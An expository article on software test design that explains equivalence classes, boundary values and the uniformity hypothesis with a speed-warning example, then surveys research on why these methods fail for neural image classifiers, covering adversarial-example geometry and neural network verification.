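# Equivalence classes, boundary values and robustness testing in high-dimensional input spaces

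## How testers choose inputs: equivalence classes and boundary values

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing each output with the one the requirements specify. Testers can almost never run every input. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, and trying a billion of them each second would take more than 580 years. Testers therefore pick a small number of inputs from the *input space*, the set of all inputs a program could receive. Two techniques for doing this are widely used. In equivalence partitioning, the tester divides the input space into *equivalence classes*, sets of inputs that the program should treat alike, and tests one member of each. In boundary value analysis, the tester adds *boundary values*, inputs at or next to the edge between two classes. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering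 — Software testing — Part 4* (2021), the international standard for test techniques, lists both among the techniques that start from a specification, a description of what the program should do.

Equivalence classes and boundary values suit programs that take a few numbers or menu choices. Much newer software takes camera images, other sensor data or free text, where a single input can consist of many thousands of separate values. Nobody has a method for dividing such high-dimensional input spaces into classes that is known to work as well as the methods for a few numbers. Researchers have proposed various substitutes.

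### A speed warning

For example, a function in a car's software might receive the speed in km/h as a 16-bit integer, which can hold any value from −32,768 to 32,767. The function must report a sensor fault for any value outside 0 to 250 and warn the driver at valid speeds above 130. From these requirements, a tester would divide the 65,536 possible inputs into four classes. Two are valid: 0 to 130 (131 values, no warning) and 131 to 250 (120 values, warning). The other two are invalid: the 32,768 negative values and the 32,517 values above 250. The tester could try one value from inside each class, such as −40, 60, 200 and 300. These four tests would expose a missing range check, or a warning that comes on at low speed and goes off at high speed.

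They would not expose a programmer who wrote "at least 130" for "more than 130". That program gives the wrong answer for exactly one input out of 65,536. Slips of this kind sit at the edges by their nature, because confusing "at least" with "more than", or mistyping a limit by one, changes the output only right beside that limit. Six boundary tests cover the three edges in the example:

| Input | Correct output | Coding error that the test exposes |
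|---|---|---|
| −1 | fault report | no lower limit, or one set too low |
| 0 | no warning | "more than 0" for "at least 0", so that a parked car triggers a fault report |
| 130 | no warning | "at least 130" for "more than 130" |
| 131 | warning | "more than 131" for "at least 131" |
| 250 | warning | "less than 250" for "at most 250", so that the warning vanishes at top speed |
| 251 | fault report | no upper limit, or one set too high, so that a broken sensor triggers a speed warning |

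Boundary value analysis depends on the inputs having an order. ISTQB's *Boundary Value Analysis white paper* (2025), from the board that certifies software testers internationally, distinguishes a border, which lies between two areas, from boundary values, which belong to one class and mark its limits. A general mathematical definition of a boundary needs topology, so for its entry-level certificate the board considers only ordered classes, where the boundary values are the smallest and largest members. Speeds can be ordered this way, but it is much less clear how to order photographs of pedestrians.

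The number of possible tests grows quickly as inputs are added. Eclipse S-CORE's *Verification methods and derivation techniques*, guidance from an open-source automotive software project, includes values one step inside each limit (here 1 and 249) and one ordinary value for comparison. It recommends varying one input at a time while the others stay at ordinary values, and combining boundary values where inputs depend on each other. With ten inputs and six boundary values each, varying one input at a time takes 60 tests, while testing every combination takes more than 60 million.

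### What makes a set of inputs a class

The speed example looks obvious because the requirements specify the boundaries. *Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020), a report for the US Navy, covers the general case, starting from the definition in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Under that definition, testing a representative of a class is equivalent to testing any other member. Cantone notes a small slip in the wording, which calls the whole division of inputs a class when each class is only one part of it. To produce such a division, a relation between inputs must have three properties: every input is related to itself; if *a* is related to *b*, then *b* is related to *a*; and if *a* is related to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* is related to *c*.

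Closeness alone does not give a tester classes, because it lacks the last property. If two numbers are related when they differ by at most 2, then 3 is related to 5 and 5 to 7, but 3 is not related to 7. The relation "requires the same output" has all three properties, and it yields the four classes of the speed function.

Cantone proposes treating two inputs as equivalent if they drive the program along the same path through its code. This is also a proper equivalence relation, but its classes depend on the code, which may be wrong. If the programmer typed 140 instead of 130, the paths divide the valid speeds at 140. Tests at 60 and 200 then cover both valid paths and pass, even though the program gives the wrong answer for all ten speeds from 131 to 140. The requirements put the boundary at 130, so a test at 131 finds the error. Whichever way testers draw the classes, they rely on the *uniformity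 hypothesis*, the assumption that a program which passes one test in a class passes them all.

Testers can draw equivalence classes from requirements only if someone wrote the requirements down, which is often not the case even for ordinary software. In *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026), firmware developers and test engineers in the car industry stressed that they need equivalence classes for systematic coverage. But they found the classes very hard to derive by hand, because the input spaces were large, the behavior depended on hidden internal states, and old firmware came without precise expected outputs.

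### What the safety standards ask for

Car makers need equivalence classes partly because of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. It grades the rigor of development by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Part 6, on software, requires engineers to derive the test cases for a single software unit by methods from a list of four: analysis of requirements, equivalence classes, boundary values, and error guessing based on experience (ISO, 2018). Equivalence classes and boundary values are "recommended" at level A and "highly recommended" at B, C and D. The notes extend boundary analysis to values approaching and crossing the boundaries and to values out of range, as in the six tests above. ISO published this second edition in December 2018, confirmed it in 2024 and has since marked it for revision (ISO, 2018). *ISO/WD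 26262-6*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, lists a working draft of the next edition, begun in October 2024.

In aviation the corresponding document is DO-178C, issued by the US standards body RTCA and dated January 2012. Its European equivalent is ED-12C. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics, still listed ED-12C as the standard to learn on its course page *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards* in October 2026. Cantone reports that, under this guidance, testers should exercise whole-number and real-number inputs with valid equivalence classes and boundary values in what DO-178C calls normal-range tests, and choose values from the invalid classes for robustness tests. In the speed example, 0, 130, 131 and 250 are normal-range tests, and −1 and 251 are robustness tests.

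### Two meanings of robustness

Robustness in avionics thus means coping with abnormal inputs. Part 6 of ISO 26262 uses the word similarly, giving the example of a unit's robustness "against erroneous inputs". Machine learning researchers usually mean that a model's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. More precisely, a classifier *f* is *locally robust* at an input *x*, for a distance ε, if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*′ within ε of *x*.

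A program can have one of the two properties without the other. With ε = 1, a correct speed function is locally robust at 60 but not at 130, because 131 must produce a different answer. A failure of local robustness is a fault only where the correct answer should be constant throughout the chosen distance. Conversely, an image classifier might pass the machine learning test by keeping its answer steady around every photograph in a test set, yet fail the avionics test by reporting a pedestrian with a high score when mud covers the lens.

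### From written rules to learned ones

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a label. For a classifier that accepts color images of 224 by 224 pixels, each input is a list of 150,528 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and adds a constant. In the common ReLU design, the unit then replaces a negative result with zero, so the network computes one affine function (weighted sums plus constants) on each of many regions of the input space. The last layer produces one score per label, and the network returns the label with the highest score. If "pedestrian" scores 4.1, "cyclist" 3.9 and "empty road" −2.0, the output is "pedestrian". A change in the pixels that raised the cyclist score by 0.3 and left the others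 fixed would change the output to "cyclist". The inputs at which the output changes from one label to another make up the network's *decision boundary*.

Developers collect images with correct labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step so that the correct labels score higher. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the resulting function as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". No line in it corresponds to the 130 in the speed function. Testers cannot use code paths to divide the images into useful classes either. In a typical network, every image passes through the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so Cantone's relation would put all images into a single class.

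Standards bodies have begun to write separate documents for such components. ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It covers machine learning in general but not the details of deep neural networks, and has been due for revision since February 2026. The aviation guidelines, ED-324/ARP6983, were still a draft in late October 2026. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, gave a target date of June 2026, which EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, later changed to December 31, 2026.

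### Can the old methods test a learned component?

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed which software requirements in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 Part 6 could apply to machine learning. They saw two obstacles, which were that a learned component has no complete specification and that people cannot easily read its inner workings. They calculated the share of recommended methods that would still apply under each obstacle, counting highly recommended methods double. For testing, the missing specification was by far the larger problem. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods still applied, compared with 52% with a readable implementation but no specification.

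Requirements without specified boundaries are also hard to avoid, because they are the reason for using machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers use machine learning only where a programmed component will not do. For example, a requirement to detect obstacles within 10 meters can be stated precisely and met with suitable sensors and signal processing. Developers can't be as precise about a requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 meters, because there is no complete list of conditions that make something a pedestrian. If developers follow this rule, they will use learned components where the requirements do not specify the boundaries.

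Salay and Czarnecki propose a partial specification in place of a complete one, a formal constraint that every input and output of the component must satisfy. They give three kinds of example for a pedestrian classifier. A sufficient condition is that a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian, although a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian too. A necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. An invariant is that moving the content of the image one pixel to the right must not change the answer. They judge all four of the standard's methods for deriving test cases, including equivalence classes and boundary values, "directly applicable to ML given a partial specification".

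The condition at the end of that sentence matters most. The height rule gives two classes and a boundary, so a tester can plan a test just below 8 feet. But the classifier takes an image as input, not a height. The tester has to choose an image of a particular tall object, with its own lighting, background and distance, and the rule doesn't establish whether the classifier treats all such images alike. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge another weakness in the sufficient condition. It defines "pedestrian" through "leg", "arm" and "head", which nobody can fully specify in pixels either. Invariants avoid this problem because a tester can shift an image by one pixel and require the same label without defining a pedestrian. However, this only checks a pair of images and doesn't divide the rest of the input space into classes.

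Salay and Czarnecki also use these methods to set requirements for the whole data set, including the training images, so that it covers the input space and represents high-risk situations more heavily. Test results are less informative for a trained classifier than for an ordinary software unit. Under ISO 26262, each failure of a software unit is serious and needs careful assessment, whereas a classifier normally gets some of its test images wrong. A classifier may also pass a test by reaching the right label for the wrong reason. Salay and Czarnecki add a requirement to analyze why each test passed or failed.

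They describe each part of a divided input space as a set of inputs "intended to produce similar behaviour". An engineer can check whether the inputs do so for the speed function by reading a few lines of code, but has to run experiments to find out for a trained network.

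## The assumption that one test can stand for its class

Engineers who test the speed warning only at 60 and 200 km/h rely on the uniformity hypothesis for the other 249 valid speeds. Testers worked this way long before anyone wrote the assumption as a formula. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, did so while building a theory of how to derive tests from requirements expressed in mathematical logic. A more compact version appears in a later survey by Gaudel, *Testing can be formal, too*. Take a program *P*, a set of inputs *D*, and a requirement Φ that *P* should satisfy at every input. The uniformity hypothesis for *P* on *D* is then:

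For every *t*₀ in *D*: if *P* satisfies Φ(*t*₀), then *P* satisfies Φ(*t*) for every *t* in *D*.

The formula covers every choice of *t*₀, so if *P* fails at one input in *D*, it cannot pass at another, because that pass would imply a pass everywhere in *D*. The program is therefore either right or wrong throughout *D*, and a single test shows which. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, apply this assumption to the set of all possible tests. The tester covers the set with subsets, which may overlap, and assumes for each subset that a program passing one of its tests would pass the rest.

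Bernot and colleagues admit that this is a strong hypothesis and may look unreasonable. They argue that testers assume it anyway, usually without mentioning it, and that an explicit assumption is easier to examine.

### A claim about the program

The requirements for the speed warning specify the correct answer at every speed from 131 to 250, but the code may not follow them. The uniformity hypothesis holds on that class if the code uses 130 as the threshold and fails if it uses 140. Studying the requirements therefore cannot confirm the hypothesis, and testers have to reconsider it whenever the program changes.

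Bernot and colleagues build this assumption into their definitions by always pairing a set of tests with a set of hypotheses about the program. If the program satisfies the hypotheses and passes the tests, it is correct. Stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests. A tester who assumes almost nothing about the program has to run every possible test, while one who assumes that it is correct runs none.

Gaudel and Le Gall show the trade-off on a small example, a container of whole numbers with one operation to check whether a number is in it and another to remove a number. Six rules define these operations, and Gaudel and Le Gall cover each rule with one test. Under one rule, a number *x* that differs from the number added last is in the container exactly when it is among the remaining numbers. The test for this rule searches for 1 in a container with 0 and 3, where 0 was added last, and the answer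 should match a search for 1 in a container with only 3. A faulty program that checks only the number added last answers "no" both times and passes. It also passes the other two tests of the search operation, yet it cannot find the 3 in the first container.

The tester can fix this by splitting the class, substituting the definition of the search operation into the rule. This gives three cases: nothing remains in the container, the next number is *x*, or the next number is something else. A test of the second case exposes the faulty program. The tester could keep splitting forever, and each round weakens the hypothesis and adds tests. In the authors' experience, one or two rounds are enough for what test engineers consider good coverage.

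### Why the assumption often holds for code

The uniformity hypothesis has some basis for ordinary code. A program with few branches runs the same instructions on very large sets of inputs, and a wrong instruction is usually wrong for nearly all of them. Hierons gives the example of a utility bill in *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*. A customer pays a fixed price per unit of water and another per unit of electricity, with 20% off the electricity after buying at least *b* units of water. If the programmer enters the wrong price for water, every bill that includes water is wrong, so one ordinary test exposes the error. This works partly because two different straight-line formulas in one variable agree at no more than one point.

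Hierons calls this kind of error a computation fault, in which the program applies the wrong formula to a whole class. In a domain fault, the formulas are right but the border between two classes is in the wrong place. Tests from the middle of a class normally miss a domain fault, as they did in the speed function with the mistyped limit.

A program's branches divide its input space into domains, one for each path through the code. *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing* (White and Cohen, 1980) presents a method for domain faults that places tests on and near the borders of each domain. White and Cohen also worked out the conditions under which the method is reliable, chiefly that the borders are straight.

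Suppose the discount on the utility bill starts at 100 units of water. A tester might choose two points on the border, with 100 units of water and either 10 or 500 of electricity, and one just outside it, with 99.9 units of water and 255 of electricity. If the program grants the discount at the first two points and refuses it at the third, and its border is a straight line, then that border is misplaced by at most 0.2 units of water between the first two points. If the border may curve, a program could pass all three tests and still wrongly refuse the discount to customers who use 20 to 200 units of electricity.

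Even with straight borders, a poorly chosen test can miss an error. Hierons considers a customer who buys exactly *b* units of water and no electricity. This input lies on the border, but the 20% discount comes off a charge of zero, so the bill is the same with or without it. The program could start the discount at any higher amount of water and still pass. To find a misplaced border, the tester needs an input close to it for which the two formulas give different results.

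### Perfect classes amount to a proof

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, describe classes that work perfectly as homogeneous, meaning that the program succeeds on all members of a class or fails on all of them. This is the uniformity hypothesis. They point out that when a program passes its tests and later fails in use, the cause is always a class that was not homogeneous. Testers can always blame the definition of the class afterwards, since a finer division would have separated the inputs on which the program succeeds from those on which it fails.

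One can construct homogeneous classes by grouping the inputs by the output that the specification requires, grouping them again by the output that the program gives, and intersecting the two groupings. All inputs in a class then have the same required output and the same actual output, so the program is right on all of them or wrong on all of them. Hamlet and Taylor prove that a program which passes one test from each of these classes is correct. But the theorem is of no use for testing, because a tester who could list the non-empty classes would already know whether the program is correct. It is correct exactly when every class whose required and actual outputs differ is empty.

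Their example is a program that receives the three side lengths of a triangle and reports whether it is equilateral, isosceles or scalene. Suppose a programmer compares only the first two sides before printing "equilateral". The program handles (5, 5, 5), (8, 5, 5) and (3, 4, 5) correctly, so it passes one test for each required answer. It fails on (5, 5, 8), which belongs to the class "should be isosceles, prints equilateral". A tester who knew that this class had members would already know that the program was faulty and would not need the test.

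Unless the classes are homogeneous, choosing a test within a class may be as hard as choosing one from the whole input space, and establishing that they are homogeneous comes close to proving the program correct by other means. The ideal requirements for test selection that Goodenough and Gerhart set out in the 1970s ran into a similar problem. According to the survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), researchers soon recognized that no computable criterion could satisfy these requirements and turned to practical approximations.

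### Partition tests against random tests

In practice, testers work with groups that are only roughly uniform. A *cell* is a group in a proposed division that nobody has shown to behave uniformly. It was natural to expect that testing one input from every cell would still beat testing the same number of inputs chosen at random. Glenford Myers's well-known 1979 textbook had described random testing as probably the poorest method of all.

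Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared the two by simulation and concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective. The comparison rests on two short formulas. If a program fails on a share θ of its inputs, then *n* random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

If the tester instead draws one test from each of *K* cells with failure rates θ₁ to θ_K, the probability is

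1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) … (1 − θ_K).

If a program fails on 1% of all inputs, and all the failures lie in one of 25 equally large cells, that cell has a failure rate of 25%. Partition testing with one test per cell then finds a failure with probability 0.25, and 25 random tests find one with probability 0.22. For this simple model, Hamlet and Taylor show that random testing is never less than about 63% as effective as partition testing. It comes close to that limit only when the bad cell fails on nearly all its inputs, in which case ten cells are enough to lower the figure to 65%.

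Duran and Ntafos used a less tidy model, with 25 or 50 cells of random size. Each cell had a 2% chance of being bad, meaning that the program failed on more than 98% of its inputs, and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. The two methods did about equally well, and 32 random tests matched 25 partition tests. Hamlet and Taylor found the result so counterintuitive that they varied every parameter of the model. In one series, they made the cells steadily more uniform, moving the bad cells toward total failure and the other cells toward none:

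| Failure rate in bad cells | Failure rate in other cells | Chance of finding a failure, partition testing | Chance of finding a failure, random testing | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 0–20% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 90–100% | 0–10% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 95–100% | 0–5% | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 99–100% | 0–1% | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The paper reports that random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every variation on this model. The reported ratios are higher than those calculated from the probabilities beside them, probably because they are averages of the ratios for many simulated programs. In the last row, 0.34 divided by 0.49 is 0.69. Uniform cells therefore helped rather more than the paper's summary suggests, but even with them, partition testing missed every failure in about half of the programs.

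Partition testing did better when Hamlet and Taylor put the failures where random tests seldom go. In one experiment, most random inputs fell in a single exposed cell and few fell in the 24 hidden cells. For programs with a low overall failure rate, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden cell had at least a 1% chance of being a cell where every input fails. When that chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partition testing has an advantage only when it samples more heavily where failures are likely. They suggest "suspicion testing", which means extra tests for routines that were written by the least experienced programmer, have failed before or were changed late.

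Dividing the inputs into cells can also make testing less effective. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs, divided into a cell of 900 and a cell of 100, and fails on ten of them. Testing one input drawn at random from each cell has a 10% chance of finding a failure if all ten are in the small cell, but only a 1.1% chance if all ten are in the large one. Two tests drawn at random from all the inputs have a 2% chance either way. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review the proof that allocating tests in proportion to cell size is the only method that is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. The guaranteed gain is small. In an experiment with errors planted in published programs, a refined form of this strategy improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at best.

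All these comparisons concern the chance of finding a failure. Finding none is even weaker evidence about the program. Hamlet and Taylor estimate that one passed test in each of 100 cells supports high confidence only that the program fails in fewer than about 1 in 25 uses.

### Boundary values in avionics code

Boundary values did much better in a study of real faults. *An Empirical Analysis of Equivalence Partitioning, Boundary Value Analysis and Random Testing* (Reid, 1997) examined an operational avionics system of about 20,000 lines of Ada code, using its fault reports to identify the faulty modules. For each fault, Reid worked out every input that would make the module fail and every input that each technique allowed a tester to choose. This gave an exact probability of detection for each technique that did not depend on which particular tests were chosen.

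Boundary value analysis had a mean probability of 0.79 of detecting a fault, using 13.6 tests per module. Equivalence partitioning had a mean probability of 0.33, using 7.6 tests. Eight random tests per module were as effective as equivalence partitioning, but random testing needed about 50,000 tests to match boundary value analysis.

Reid's thesis, *Software Component Testing* (1997), reports as a correction that an error in the developers' test setup had hidden three of the faults, which their original tests should have caught. Without those faults, and using the smallest set of tests for each technique, boundary value analysis still reached 0.75, while equivalence partitioning fell to 0.16. Six random tests were then enough to beat equivalence partitioning.

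The developers had already run tests that took every branch of every module in both directions, so the faults that were easiest to find were gone. This probably raised the share of misplaced borders among the remaining faults. All the conditions in the modules were linear, so the borders were straight, as White and Cohen's method requires. Reid studied a single system and does not extend the results to others.

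Hamlet and Taylor's simulations would predict the tie between equivalence partitioning and random testing. Their model draws tests evenly from each cell, as a tester does when picking any convenient member of a class, and it includes no boundary tests. Domain faults affect only a thin strip of inputs. In *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis of Specifications and Programs*, Zhao, Lyu and Min also find that partition testing is relatively ineffective against small shifts in a border.

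The inputs beside a border form a cell of the kind that favors partition testing, since random tests almost never reach it and programmers often get it wrong. In the speed function, a mistyped "at least 130" gives the wrong result for one input in 65,536. A set of 50,000 random tests has only about a 53% chance of finding the error, while a single test at 130 always finds it. Boundary tests therefore work because testers know where programmers make mistakes, and they depend on the tester knowing where the border should be. The tester also needs to know which inputs are close together. Hierons finds closeness fairly easy to define for numbers and less clear for strings of text.

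### Three requirements for a useful division

If one passed test is to count for a whole class, the division of the input space has to meet three requirements:

1. A tester can decide which class an input belongs to without trusting the system under test.
2. The system behaves uniformly within each class, so that it is right on all members or wrong on all of them.
3. There are few enough classes to test.

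Any two of them are easy to satisfy together. If every input has its own class, membership is obvious and uniformity is certain, but the tester has to try every input. Classes based on the required output are few, and membership follows from the requirements, but the program may be right on some members and wrong on others, as the triangle program was.

Hamlet and Taylor combine required and actual outputs, which gives a small number of uniform classes. For an image classifier with the labels "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road", there are at most nine, one for each pair of correct and returned labels. But to find out which class a new image belongs to, the tester has to run the classifier on it and check the answer, and the classes were supposed to make that test unnecessary.

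## Why pixel space has no usable classes or edges

An image classifier receives only color values, so a tester who wanted to divide its inputs into classes as directly as the speeds would have to use those values. A 224-by-224-pixel color image has 150,528 of them, each a whole number from 0 to 255. This allows about 10^362,500 different images, compared with 65,536 possible inputs for the speed function.

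The tester could still vary one input at a time, trying the two lowest and two highest values of each, and add one test with every input at an ordinary value. With *n* inputs this takes 4*n* + 1 tests, or 602,113 for the image. A classifier can process that many images in a reasonable time, but the tester learns almost nothing from them. All but one of the tests use the same photograph with a single color value set to 0, 1, 254 or 255. Passing them all shows only that the classifier's answer for that photograph stays the same when one color value is set to an extreme.

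### Extreme pixel values are not edges

The edge at 130 km/h matters because the correct answer changes there. A pixel's color range has no such edge. A pedestrian can wear a black or white coat and stand anywhere in the picture, so any value at any pixel can occur with or without a pedestrian. Whether an image contains a pedestrian depends on how thousands of values relate to each other, so the value of a single pixel can't determine it.

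Nearly every image also contains boundary values, whereas only six speeds were boundary values. If every color value were random, an image would have about 1,176 values at exactly 0 or 255, and only one image in 10^513 would have none.

Pixel space also has no invalid classes to test. Any list of 150,528 whole numbers from 0 to 255 is a valid image, even if it shows only static. When mud covers the lens, every value is still in range, so a range check like the one for a broken speed sensor would not detect the problem.

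### A chain from one label to another

Testers cannot form classes by grouping similar images, because similarity does not carry over from one pair to the next, as with the numbers that differ by at most 2. For example, a tester can turn a photograph of a pedestrian into one of an empty road by repeatedly moving every color value one level toward its value in the second photograph. This takes at most 255 steps, and no step is large enough for anyone to notice. If images that look the same belonged to the same class, the pedestrian and the empty road would share a class, and so would any other two images.

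The correct answer has to change somewhere along the chain, perhaps after a stretch of images with no clear answer. Wherever a tester draws the line, the images on either side of it look identical. Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, point out that nobody knows where these boundaries should be, since anyone who did could program the classifier directly. Instead, they take all images within a fixed distance of each labeled image, called a ball, and expect the same label throughout. Where balls around differently labeled images overlap, they treat the correct answer as uncertain and report no faults.

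### How far apart labeled images lie

Such balls are useful only if they can be reasonably wide without overlapping. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this on four image datasets. They scaled color values to between 0 and 1 and defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single color value (the ℓ∞ distance). They call data *r-separated* if any two examples with different labels are at least 2*r* apart, so that balls of radius *r* around them can touch but not overlap.

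| Dataset | Change usually allowed in attack experiments | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

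The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by 54 of the 255 brightness levels in at least one color value, while attack experiments usually allow changes of up to 8 levels. Yang and colleagues first had to remove a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

They also prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the data are separated. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image with each label and returns the label with the smallest distance. A picture of a dog is at distance 0 from the dogs and at least 2*r* from everything else. After a change smaller than *r*, it is still less than *r* from the dogs and more than *r* from the rest, so the classifier still returns "dog".

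This finding lets testers expect one answer in a small neighborhood around each labeled image, and a network that gives another answer there has probably made a mistake. But the finding concerns images in datasets, and the chain from the pedestrian to the empty road runs through images that are in no dataset. Yang and colleagues say their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on all the images the data came from. Their classifier needs the distance to every possible dog image, which nobody can compute, and the training methods they tested did not match it.

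A neighborhood can also be too wide. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes limited changes to MNIST digits that alter which digit people see. Networks trained for robustness often still give these images their original label, and more robust networks disagree with human labelers more often. The right radius depends on where people start to see something else, which a tester cannot determine from the pixels.

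### Why the nearest error is so close

The network's decision boundary usually lies much closer to an image than the point where people would label it differently. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains this by linking the distance from an image to the network's nearest error with the network's error rate on noisy images. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in all color values.

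Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly and its decision boundary nearby is flat, at distance *d*. Add random noise by drawing a change to each color value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a weighted sum of all the changes, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The noisy image ends up on the wrong side if this part exceeds *d*. If Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*, the error rate is

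μ = Φ(−*d*/σ),

and solving for the distance gives

*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. This distance does not depend on the number of color values *n*, but the length of the noise does, and is typically σ√*n*. In three dimensions, the noise has a length of about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values the length is 5.5, and for the image of 224 by 224 pixels it is 39. A classifier can therefore be correct after 99 out of 100 random changes of length 39 and still fail after a change about 170 times shorter in a specific direction. Changing 3,500 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level each gives a change of length 0.23.

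The decision boundary of a real network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used the network's gradients to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. An ImageNet network mistook a panda for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at distance 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. Another search, which accepted any wrong label, found an error at 0.024. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images, caused the largest deviation from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted.

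For a given error rate, a flat boundary also keeps the typical noisy image as far as possible from an error. By a classical theorem on the normal distribution, if any model gets a share μ < 1/2 of noisy images wrong, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy images, not to the clean image they came from. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion without noise, showing that if a class takes up enough of a high-dimensional space, nearly every point in it lies close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

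Testers chose which speeds to try by how close they were to an edge, but this does not work for photographs, because nearly every photograph is close to an edge of an ordinary image classifier. The edge is also of a different kind, since near the panda the network's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same.

### A clean class that still fails

These problems can arise even without vague labels like "pedestrian". *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses a task with exact labels. Each input is a list of 500 numbers representing a point on one of two spheres around the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. A tester can determine the correct answer by calculating the point's distance from the origin, so each sphere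 is a perfect equivalence class as far as the requirements go.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving only along the sphere, so that the correct answer stayed the same. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Passing 20 million tests therefore did not establish that the network was right on the whole class.

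For this data, they prove a limit that applies to any model. If a model classifies a given share of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹ of that share, divided by √*n*. With 500 dimensions and 99% accuracy, this is about 0.1. The distance is small because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if all of a model's errors sit in a single cap around one pole, a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, so it is close to nearly every point.

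But the spheres are a special case. Below 100 dimensions, the search no longer found errors. A network designed for the problem learned to separate the spheres perfectly when given unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a nearly perfect classifier for them that withstands attacks.

Handwritten digits also differ from the spheres in that they vary mostly along a few directions, whereas the spheres extend equally in all of them. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that contained 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows networks whose errors are much farther from the images.

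### Proving one ball uniform

Engineers can show that the uniformity hypothesis holds for a small ball around a single input by proving that the network is locally robust there and assuming that the correct answer does not change within the ball. If the network passes a test at the center, it is then correct on every input in the ball.

The leading tools start from the range that each color value may take and calculate, layer by layer, limits on the network's outputs. If these limits guarantee that the original label scores highest, the proof is complete. Usually the limits are too loose at first, so the tool splits the problem, for example into the inputs that switch a certain unit on and those that leave it off. It calculates tighter limits for each part and keeps splitting until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

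*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how such tools performed in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. Some of these properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to all inputs, but the report's description does not give the size of the changes. But on traffic sign classifiers, with changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels allowed, α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 properties and found counterexamples to 36.

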